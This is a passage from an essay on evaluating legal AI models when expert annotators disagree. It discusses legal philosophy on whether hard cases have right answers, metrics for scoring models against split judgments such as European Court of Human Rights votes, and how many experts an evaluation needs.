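| What could change the answer | The surrounding paragraphs, or a later ruling on the duty |

This arrangement suits an evaluation well because it can produce a score and still keep a record of the disagreement. But the comparison with courts has limits. A court's majority binds the parties because the law gives the court that power, while two annotators who outvote a third have no power to settle what the law is. Judges also hear argument and write their reasons for readers who will criticize them, whereas an annotation project that records only "2 to 1" loses the dissenter's reasons.

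### Experts chosen for competence

Xu, Santosh and Plank compare collecting preference data to running a survey. The developer should define a target population, recruit under-represented groups and correct the results if the sample is unbalanced. This would be a poor way to find out whether a limitation period has expired. An evaluator asks lawyers because they know more about the question than the public does, and a representative sample of the public would mostly add guesses.

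In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from "democratic" labeling, where everyone's view counts, to "expert-driven" labeling, where only some people's views do. Setting a community's norms belongs near the democratic end, and a task that needs medical knowledge belongs near the expert-driven end. They ask researchers to choose a point on the spectrum openly. A majority vote makes this choice implicitly by giving every annotator equal weight.

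Most legal criteria belong near the expert-driven end of the spectrum, so differences in public values are a weak reason to keep lawyers' conflicting labels. Accuracy is a better reason. If competent lawyers hold two defensible readings of a provision, a model that presents one of them as settled law misinforms its user, and the evaluator needs a record of both readings to notice the mistake.

The survey comparison is still useful for deciding which population the lawyers are supposed to represent. For a client about to go to court, that population is the judges who might hear the case. A split among those judges would indicate the client's chances, whereas a split between a law student and a professor would not. Chew and colleagues warn that stable groups of annotators may reflect unequal expertise, with specialists in one group and novices in another, rather than several truths.

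Some criteria in a legal evaluation concern the public. Beauchemin and colleagues asked law students whether rewritten insurance clauses were easier to read, but policyholders are better placed to judge that. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise, which is plainly right for readability. In the same evaluation, evaluators can ask lawyers whether an exclusion still has its legal effect and policyholders whether they understand it, without averaging the two groups' answers.

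### Whether hard cases have one right answer

Whether expert disagreement can be legitimate in law also depends on a dispute in legal philosophy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nearly every legal question has a right answer, even when lawyers can't agree on it. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and hardly any of the legislators had thought about it.

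Dworkin observes that lawyers treat a contract as either valid, in which case a judge has a duty to enforce it, or not valid, in which case the judge has a duty to refuse. He calls concepts like validity "dispositive". Someone who denies that Tom's case has a right answer might mean that the law has a third category between valid and invalid. A legal system could create one, for instance by calling contracts with people aged 16 to 20 "inchoate" and letting judges decide whether to enforce them. But lawyers don't speak as if such a category existed everywhere, and dispositive concepts are meant to ensure that a judge always has one duty or the other.

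The denial might instead mean that neither answer is true, much as it may be neither true nor false that someone on the border of middle age is middle-aged. One argument for this is that a statement can't be true if people who knew all the plain facts still couldn't prove it. Dworkin replies with a literary game in which players debate questions about David Copperfield that Dickens left open, and prefer whichever answer better explains what Dickens did write. They can't prove their answers, but they can give reasons and recognize a stronger case. The novel gives no reason to prefer any answer about David's blood type, so the players shouldn't assert one.

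Dworkin argues that law is like this game. A legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports that claim more than its opposite. The best justification has to fit the settled law and be attractive as political morality. In a developed legal system with a great many settled rules, ties between opposing claims will be "so rare as to be exotic". Dissenting opinions are not evidence of ties, because a dissent also argues that one side has the better case.

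Hart and later philosophers in that tradition disagree. An essay in an American Philosophical Association newsletter explains that Hart thought law consists of rules from recognized sources and that these rules are only partly determinate. Judges therefore need discretion in hard cases. Tom's case fell in the penumbra of "sacrilegious", where it is unclear whether the word applies, so the law had not settled the case before the judge did.

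Critics also doubt that Dworkin's method always yields an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* describes a problem for theories that treat fit and moral appeal as separate tests. One set of principles may fit the existing rules better while another is morally more attractive, and neither test determines how much fit a judge should give up for moral appeal. Dworkin protested that he never meant the two to be separate, and in some later versions of the theory, morality determines from the start how statutes and decisions affect people's rights.

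The two views have different consequences for labels.

| Situation | Dworkin | Hart's successors |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers dispute a point that no court has settled | One label is almost certainly right, though nobody may be able to prove it | Possibly neither label is right, and "unsettled" is more accurate |
| Most experts choose the same label | Evidence for that label, but the minority may be right | Evidence of how lawyers read the rule, which can't by itself close a gap |
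| A court then decides the point | The court may have got the law wrong | The court may have filled a gap in the law |

Dworkin's view and that of Hart's successors both give a reason to keep the dissenting label. It may turn out to be the correct one, as Dworkin's view allows, and Hart's successors hold that deleting it makes unsettled law look settled. The two views differ over scoring, since only Dworkin's permits a single target label for every item.

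Dworkin's view also challenges the argument from plural values. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, explains that Dworkin considered legal arguments to be arguments about political morality, so his view depended on most evaluative questions having one right answer. On this view, a question can be entirely about values and still have only one correct answer, so when people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, though they may all deserve a hearing.

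An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, partly because many annotation criteria fall outside it. Dworkin's argument that there are only two possible answers applies to questions like whether a contract is valid, which determine what a judge must do. Labeling a sentence "normative" or an opinion "formalistic" usually has no such consequence, so the argument doesn't apply, and a project can add a third category just as a legislature could create the inchoate contract.

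Instructions can also avoid some of the dispute by separating the question of what the law now is from the question of how a court should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* notes that, for theorists who accept gaps in the law, legal reasoning may mean answering either question. Two lawyers might agree that the law on Sunday contracts is unsettled and still disagree about who should win. If the only question on the form is "Is the contract valid?", their answers will show the disagreement but not that both think the law is unsettled.

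### Objections to keeping every label

Some disagreement is error, and preserving it would give careless work the same weight as a careful reading. But a project can check quality without penalizing people for being in the minority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend qualification rounds, checks of whether each annotator's own answers are consistent, and control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree.

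They also ask researchers to state in advance which disagreements are acceptable. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". A legal project might accept either "rule" or "fact" for the asylum sentence and reject any label whose reason relies on a repealed statute. The objection rules out treating every label as equally good, but it doesn't justify deleting labels that pass such checks.

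A second problem is that two experts' judgments don't show how opinion is distributed across the profession. Two randomly chosen lawyers will disagree 18 percent of the time if 10 percent of lawyers hold a minority view, and 50 percent of the time if the profession is evenly divided. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how large the minority is. Agreement can also mislead. Xu, Santosh and Plank mention a pair of sentences about technological progress that 100 people labeled. Eighty-two said that the second sentence followed from the first, 17 chose "neutral" and one saw a contradiction. Two people drawn at random from that group would agree about 70 percent of the time, and their labels would then give no sign that others disagreed.

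When two experts disagree, the evaluator should not claim that half of all lawyers hold each view. Both readings are still worth keeping, even if nobody knows how common each one is, because a lawyer preparing a case wants to hear the opposing argument whether 10 or 50 percent of colleagues accept it.

Keeping both labels could also make almost any answer count as correct. Suppose the French study had counted a model as correct whenever it matched either annotator. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 75 percent, compared with 44 percent against the gold labels, because it would have received credit for all 339 disputed passages. To avoid this, an evaluator can require a model to identify the dispute or give a reason that an expert accepts, and can report disputed items separately. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a case study of how to evaluate multimodal models, separates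 agreed from disputed items.

Courts and public offices should treat like cases alike, so there is an objection to preserving disagreement in law that matters less for hate speech or cocktail recipes. If a benefits office used a model that reproduced the spread of lawyers' opinions, two applicants with the same facts might get different results. This is a strong argument against random variation in decisions but a weaker one against variation in the evaluation data, because an office can apply one reading consistently while recording that lawyers dispute it.

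Consistency also doesn't make a reading legitimate. A model that applies one annotator's strict standard to a million people treats them alike, but neither a legislature nor a court chose that standard. Tailoring answers to each user wouldn't solve the problem either. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalization only replaces the question with that of when to personalize. A tenant and a landlord who ask about the same lease should not each receive their preferred reading as if it were the law.

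Finally, collecting several labels per item costs more than collecting one, as Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge. Ruan and colleagues point out that expert labels are already so scarce that estimates based on them are often too imprecise to tell two models apart. An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 judgments could have one lawyer label 1,000 items, which covers more law, or have ten lawyers each label the same 100 items, which reveals more about disagreement. A mixture is usually better. Having five more lawyers label 100 of the 1,000 items adds 500 judgments, which raises the cost by half, and shows which criteria need more attention. Once a project has paid for several labels per item, keeping them all costs almost nothing.

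### Four separate decisions

People who argue about merging often treat four decisions as one: whether to collect several labels, publish them, train on them and score by them. The three positions suggest different answers to these questions, but they conflict less than they seem to in the general argument.

| Decision | Merge for a single answer | Keep because useful | Keep as an end in itself |
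|---|---|---|---|
| Collect several labels | Yes, on enough items to measure error | Yes, especially for criteria that divide experts | Yes, from people who represent those affected |
| Publish them | Useful for checking the merged label | Yes | Yes |
| Train on them | After merging or weighting them | If tests show a benefit | Yes |
| Score by them | No | Where the dispute affects the use | Yes, or give one answer and record the dissent |

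Collecting several independent labels on at least a sample is worthwhile under all three positions. Even an evaluator who trusts a single partner's judgment needs to know whether colleagues can apply the same standard.

Publishing the individual labels lets others merge them differently, which is most valuable for a benchmark that people outside the project will use. Högberg and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, an image collection labeled by about 49,000 workers in 167 countries. The documentation of its widely used 1,000-category version doesn't explain enough about the images, categories and labelers for other researchers to judge whether its ground truth suits their purpose. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also publishing how the project selected annotators, how many items each one labeled, and why it discarded any data. If the annotators are two lawyers from a small field, removing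 their names may not hide who they are, so the project should get their consent to publication before they start. If they refuse, it can still publish counts for each criterion.

Training on individual labels requires more evidence than publishing them. A model needs many examples from each lawyer to learn that lawyer's approach, and most legal data sets are small. It may also learn a strict annotator's habits as if they were a school of legal thought. The sensible test is to train one version on merged labels and another on individual labels, then compare how well each predicts new experts' judgments and how often each gives confident answers on points where those experts disagree.

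The real conflict between the positions is over scoring, where even researchers who favor keeping disagreement often merge judgments. Fleisig and colleagues cite Plank's finding that most work in this tradition still evaluates models against majority or average labels. Merging makes sense when the question has an authoritative answer, such as what a court held, or when a firm has adopted one standard for its own work. It is a mistake when users rely on the model to learn whether the law is settled, because a single label would penalize the model for correctly reporting a dispute.

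## How to score a model against several expert judgments

Suppose seven judges vote 5 to 2 that a state violated the right to a fair trial, and a model given the facts puts the probability of a violation at 95 percent. The model picked the side that won, so its accuracy on this case is 100 percent. But it gave only a 5 percent probability to the view that two of the seven judges held. An evaluator who wants to penalize the model for this needs a score that uses the votes as well as the outcome.

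### A majority label with disputed items reported separately

The simplest method scores a model against the majority label, but gives one figure for the items on which the experts agreed and another for the items they disputed:

accuracy in a group = items on which the model matches the majority / items in the group

This scoring method needs three experts per item, or two and an arbiter. The model only has to give an answer, not a probability. Projects that collect several labels per item already have the data if they keep the individual labels.

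The disputed group is often too small for a precise accuracy estimate. With 112 disputed items and an accuracy of 55 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 64 percent. The method also treats a 4–3 vote like a 6–1 vote, and it gives no credit to a model that correctly reports the law is unsettled.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. The 5–2 vote becomes 71 percent "violation" and 29 percent "no violation". Cross-entropy compares these shares, p, with the model's probabilities, q, and adds up the result over the possible answers:

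cross-entropy = −Σ p × ln(q)

In the example it is 0.89. Even a model that gave exactly 71 and 29 percent would score 0.60, because the judges' own division adds to the total. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that amount, so a perfect match scores 0:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The model's KL divergence from the votes is 0.29. Both measures need several labels per item and a probability from the model for every answer.

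Logarithmic scores such as KL divergence heavily penalize a model for assigning almost no probability to an answer that an expert chose. If the model had assigned 99.9 percent to its preferred answer instead of 95, its KL divergence would have risen from 0.29 to 1.38, even though the forecast changed by less than five percentage points. A few such items can dominate the average, and an annotator can create one by misclicking.

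### Distance between distributions

A gentler measure adds up the absolute differences between the shares and the probabilities, then halves the sum:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

With two possible answers, this is the gap between the two figures for "violation", here 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24. At 99.9 percent it would be 0.28.

Learning With Disagreements is a series of public competitions for models that predict how people disagree. As Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, earlier editions used cross-entropy, but later work found that it behaved counterintuitively. The 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance, which is the formula above without the ½. For ordered scales it used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the probability has to move. If every expert gives a legal proposition a 3, the Manhattan distance is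 the same for a model that is certain of a 2 and a model that is certain of a 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second.

A low average distance doesn't show that a model can identify which items are contested. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore add a correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), where p is the share of annotators who say "yes" and q is the model's predicted probability of "yes". Each quantity is largest when p or q is 50 percent. An evaluator needs both the average distance and the correlation, because the correlation doesn't measure whether the model favors the same answer as the majority. If 20 percent of annotators say "yes" and the model predicts 80 percent, the two quantities are equal even though the model favors the minority's answer.

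*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that neither figure measures the quality of a decision. A model can match lawyers' opinions about a contract clause and still recommend signing a bad contract.

### A test on judges' votes

The main legal test of these measures is the 2024 study of votes at the European Court of Human Rights, where about 7 percent of 17,604 decisions were split. Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, on cases from 2001 to 2016. Given the facts and a list of the articles allegedly violated, the model predicted which of those articles the Court had found violated. They tested it on 1,463 unanimous and 112 split decisions from 2017 to 2019.

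| Result, multiplied by 100 | Unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the Court's outcome | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| F1 after training on soft labels | 67.3 | 46.2 |
| Distance from the votes | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Distance after training on soft labels | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Distance after temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 |

The model did worse on split decisions by both measures. The overall F1 of 68.0 barely reflects this, because so few decisions were split. Compared with a version that saw no facts, the model was better at finding the actual outcome of unanimous decisions but slightly worse, on average, on split ones.

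The model had more trouble when judges disagreed, but among split decisions its difficulty did not track how evenly they were divided (the correlation was only −0.07). Its difficulty therefore did not distinguish a lone dissent from a 4–3 vote.

Training on soft labels brought little gain and may have hurt accuracy on split decisions. It had seemed more useful on the validation cases, which fell between the training and test periods, where it cut the distance on split decisions from 40.9 to 35.4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled by the time of the test cases, and that there were too few split decisions to learn from. The training data support the second explanation, since only 960 of the 14,513 decisions were split and the soft label was identical to the ordinary one for the other 93 percent.

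### Why less confident predictions scored better on split decisions

Temperature scaling makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same rule. With two possible answers, it works on the odds:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Xu and colleagues used the validation cases to choose the temperature, T, and got values of 5.5 to 5.8. At T = 5.5, a prediction of 95 percent (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 63 percent. The table shows how this changes the distance, multiplied by 100, for a model that initially predicts 95 percent.

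| Vote | Side the model favors | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | Majority | 5 | 37 |
| 7–0 | Minority | 95 | 63 |
| 6–1 | Majority | 9 | 23 |
| 6–1 | Minority | 81 | 49 |
| 5–2 | Majority | 24 | 8 |
| 5–2 | Minority | 66 | 35 |

The model usually favored the right side on unanimous decisions, so lowering its confidence mostly hurt its score. It was more often confidently wrong on split decisions, where lowering its confidence removed much of the penalty for those errors.

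None of this required the model to recognize a split decision. A program that always answered 50 percent would be off by 36 points on a 6–1 vote, 21 on a 5–2 vote and 7 on a 4–3 vote. About 60 percent of the split votes in seven-judge chambers were 6–1, so the program would be off by between 24 and 30 points on average, about the same as LegalBERT's 28.3 after scaling. Xu and colleagues likewise decline to call the lower figure better alignment with the judges. After scaling, fewer predictions came very close to the actual vote.

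Temperature scaling did reduce the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 23.8 to 3.0. A model that is right 63 percent of the time when it is 63 percent confident is well calibrated, but that doesn't show how the judges were divided. Calibration can even conflict with matching the judges' split. Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that if people split 62, 25 and 13 percent over three answers, a model that predicts exactly those shares counts as underconfident when calibration error is measured against the majority label.

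Kohli found the same trade-off on sentence pairs labeled by 100 people each. Mixing a large, fixed amount of doubt into every training label gave a lower KL divergence than real soft labels on the most disputed third of items (0.143 against 0.167), but more than double the divergence on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Evaluators should therefore report distances separately for agreed and disputed items, next to the result for a constant prediction of 50 percent.

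### Why the judges split

Xu and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of case divided the judges more. They measured disagreement using entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote.

| Feature of the case | Mean entropy without it | Mean entropy with it | t | Printed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-judge Grand Chamber | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
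| State with a high reputation | 0.48 | 0.51 | −4.28 | 0.00002 |
| Vulnerable applicant | 0.50 | 0.62 | −1.89 | 0.006 |
| Court later chose it as a key case | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2.46 | 0.002 |

They conclude that the social and political context of a case matters more than uncertainty in the law. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For vulnerable applicants, the printed t and p values do not match. A t of −1.89 gives a p of about 0.06 even in a large sample, so if the t value is right, the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The values for key cases don't match either, though a t of 2.46 would still be significant, with a p of about 0.014. The result for high-reputation states is solid but small, since the difference of 0.03 is a fraction of the gap between a 6–1 and a 5–2 vote.

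The averages also suggest that the tests covered only split decisions, because including the unanimous 93 percent would have brought the mean entropy close to 0 instead of 0.5. If so, the tests compare how evenly a divided court split and can't explain why it divided.

A vote share is an imperfect target for a model. The judges deliberate together, so their votes aren't independent opinions. Earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues found that the judge from the accused state dissents more often than the other judges when the Court finds a violation. A 6–1 vote may therefore reflect who was on the bench, and it doesn't mean another bench would have had a one-in-seven chance of deciding differently.

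### Predicting each expert's answer

An evaluator who cares which expert holds which view can ask the model to predict every annotator's label:

error rate = labels predicted wrongly / labels predicted

This requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to learn from.

A model that ignores dissent can have a lower error rate than one that correctly predicts how the court divides. In the 5–2 case, a model that predicts "violation" for all seven judges makes two errors. A model that predicts two dissents but attributes both to the wrong judges makes four.

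Courts with a stable membership suit this method best. *DRAssist* (2025) describes earlier work that predicted 83 percent of individual votes on the US Supreme Court from the other eight justices' votes and the voting record, without using the content of the cases. The result is also a warning that a model can predict a judge well without any grasp of the law. Xu and colleagues did not try to model individual judges in Strasbourg, who come from 46 states, serve limited terms and sit in changing groups.

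Most annotation projects have too few labels per lawyer, and personal details may be a poor substitute. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found that in two data sets on hateful and offensive language, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individual annotators and texts. Lawyers' training may matter more for legal labels than age does for offensive language, but an evaluator would have to test that.

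### Rankings that hold up with different annotators

Many evaluations exist mainly to rank models, so another approach is to test whether the ranking would change with different annotators. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as the average rank correlation between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from random subsets of them. A stability of 1 means the order never changes.

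Their scoring method assumes that each answer has a hidden level of correctness, such as wrong, partly right or right, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 point. It estimates how each annotator tends to grade answers at each level, then uses those habits to work out how likely each level is:

P(level given the grades) ∝ how common the level is × Π P(annotator's grade given the level)

credit for an answer = Σ P(level given the grades) × points for the level

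A model's score is the average credit its answers receive. HERO, the weighting method for merging labels, estimates annotators' reliability from gold labels, while STABLEVAL estimates it from the pattern of grades alone. Suppose sound and defective answers are equally common, and one lawyer judges 90 percent of them correctly while another judges 70 percent correctly. If the first calls an answer sound and the second calls it defective, the answer gets 0.79 points, the probability that it is sound, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

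Bonagiri and colleagues tried this on 960 answers from six 2023 chatbots. Each answer had about seven judgments, drawn from a pool of 65 annotators. Across random subsets of annotators, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.197 places, compared with 0.259 under majority voting. The gain is modest, and both methods put the six chatbots in the same order when all annotators were included.

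The method can make results worse when there are few annotators, which rules it out for many legal projects. On 39 medical summaries with two annotators each, ranks varied more with this method than with majority voting (0.587 against 0.503). In a simulation with three labels per answer, its scores were also further from the truth.

STABLEVAL assumes that each answer has one correct level, so it treats a lawyer who consistently applies a strict but defensible reading as making predictable mistakes. Before using it, an evaluator should check whether this assumption holds for the experts, for example by testing whether they accept one another's reasons.

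The stability check works with any scoring method. An evaluator with three lawyers can leave out each lawyer's judgments in turn and see whether the ranking of the models changes, which it may well do. In medical imaging, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) found that accounting for uncertain labels could substantially alter the ranking of competing methods.

### Two proposed metrics for plural values

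Xu, Santosh and Plank, who want to preserve variation for its own sake, suggest two further metrics but do not test them. One of them, pluralism fidelity, uses KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance to measure how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of people's answers. It therefore needs the same data as those measures and has the same weaknesses.

How the model expresses the distribution also matters. A model could match a 70–30 split among lawyers by telling 70 percent of users that a clause is valid and the rest that it is void. It could also tell every user that most lawyers consider the clause valid but a substantial minority do not. Only the second approach gives users with the same question the same advice, so a legal evaluation should score the probabilities a model states within an answer.

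Minority regret measures what a minority loses because the model wasn't built for it:

regret = benefit to the group from the best model for that group − benefit from the model under test

Suppose a minority of lawyers read exclusion clauses strictly. A model trained on everyone's labels agrees with them on 60 percent of clauses, while one trained only on their labels agrees with them on 85 percent. If benefit is measured by agreement, their regret is the difference, 25 percentage points. To calculate regret, the evaluator has to identify the groups and build or estimate the best model for each. The evaluator also has to exclude indefensible readings first, because the metric counts a group's loss even when its reading is wrong.

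### What newer language models can do

LegalBERT is tiny by current standards, and results with large language models are partly different. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition used data sets on sarcasm, irony and paraphrases, along with VariErr, the data set in which annotators checked their own reasons. Systems built on large language models took the top two places overall, both for predicting soft labels and for predicting individual annotators. The three best systems predicted each annotator first and then combined the predictions into a soft label.

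Predicting individual annotators' labels remained hard. On the irony data set, which 506 people had labeled, the best system got 28.9 percent of the labels wrong. A baseline that always gave the most frequent label got 31.6 percent wrong and finished fifth overall across the four data sets. On VariErr, which had only four annotators, a smaller model did best, with an error rate of 12.4 percent against 34.5 percent for the baseline. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations. If those included explanations for the test items, the task was much easier than predicting a lawyer's view of a new text. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the labels of someone new.

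Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model predict how people will divide. Ni and colleagues tested models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On texts that strongly divided people, models trained to reason toward verifiable answers, as in mathematics, beat comparable chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. In a sample of cases where the two types differed, the reasoning models' output mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, which lawyers plainly don't. Asking the chat models to think step by step did help, and asking a model to state a percentage worked far better than counting its answers over ten attempts.

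These results should be compared with the same baseline as LegalBERT's. In the texts that strongly divided people, the minority share was always between a third and a half, so a constant forecast of 50 percent would be off by at most 17 points. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels usually did better than the large ones on these texts.

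The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that two newer models, Luna and Sonnet 5, spread their probabilities more widely on sentences about which human annotators agreed less, at least in one data set. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-32B. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. Current models can therefore help to flag contested items, which is easier than predicting how opinion divides. Training models directly to predict the division may improve their predictions. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) does this by rewarding a model for stating probabilities that match the share of annotators who chose each label.

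Legal tests have not caught up with methods that score a model against several expert judgments. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), for example, compares language models' probabilities on 200 European Court of Human Rights cases with the Court's outcomes rather than the judges' votes.

### How many experts a distribution needs

If a share p of lawyers holds a view and an evaluator asks n of them at random, the share in the sample has a standard error of

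√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table is for a question on which 70 percent of lawyers hold one view. The third column shows how far, on average, a perfect model that always outputs 70 percent would appear to be from the sample. The last column is for a different case, in which all the experts in the sample agree. It gives the lower end of a 95 percent interval for the share of the profession that agrees with them.

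| Experts | Standard error, in points | Apparent error of a perfect model, in points | Lowest plausible share if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 29 | 16% |
| 5 | 20 | 17 | 48% |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 83% |

When two experts judge each item, a perfect model appears to be off by 29 points, and averaging over more items won't remove that error. Even if five experts all agree, the profession could still be evenly divided.

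Experiments outside law give similar numbers. Kohli trained models on labels from 3 to 100 people per item. KL divergence improved little beyond about ten people, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items were contested. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 annotators when measuring how polarized they were. An evaluation needs more annotators if it also has to account for their individual habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

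For ranking models, it may be better to spend money on more items rather than more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) instead found that up to 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile for reproducing a measured difference between two models. The first study compared only one and two ratings per item, too few to learn much about how people differ.

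### When a project can afford only two experts

When only two experts judge each item, the evaluator should report the model's score against each expert separately, next to the experts' agreement with each other, and give separate results for agreed and disputed items. Two judgments are too few to produce a usable soft label (a probability for each possible answer) for a single item, and scoring a 1–1 split as "50 percent" would reward models for matching noise. If the model gives probabilities, the report should also include how often it gave one answer a probability above, say, 90 percent on a disputed item.

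A project that can draw its two experts from a larger pool can learn more at no extra cost. Ten lawyers who each label 100 items can provide two labels for each of 500 items, with a randomly chosen pair for every item. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the model's probability of "yes", and let a and b be 1 or 0 for the two lawyers' answers. The average over all items of

(q − a) × (q − b)

then estimates the average squared gap between the model's probability and the share of the pool that would say "yes". If a model says 70 percent and 70 percent of the pool agrees, the product is 0.09 when both lawyers say "yes", −0.21 when they split and 0.49 when both say "no", and these average out to exactly 0. With 500 such items, the method could detect a typical gap of about 14 percentage points. It doesn't work if the same two lawyers label everything, because their shared habits then look like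 the opinion of the whole pool.

If the project can pay for more experts on only a few items, language models can help choose the items. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses several language models to label everything, then directs experts' attention to the labels on which the models disagree most. Evaluators using this method should add some randomly chosen items, because the items chosen for model disagreement will make experts look more divided than they are overall.

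Language models are a poor substitute for the missing experts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed on which prompting setup worked best, but their grades did not match those of the three human annotators. Adding such models to a panel of two lawyers would make the distribution of judgments look more precise while shifting it toward the grades the models have in common.
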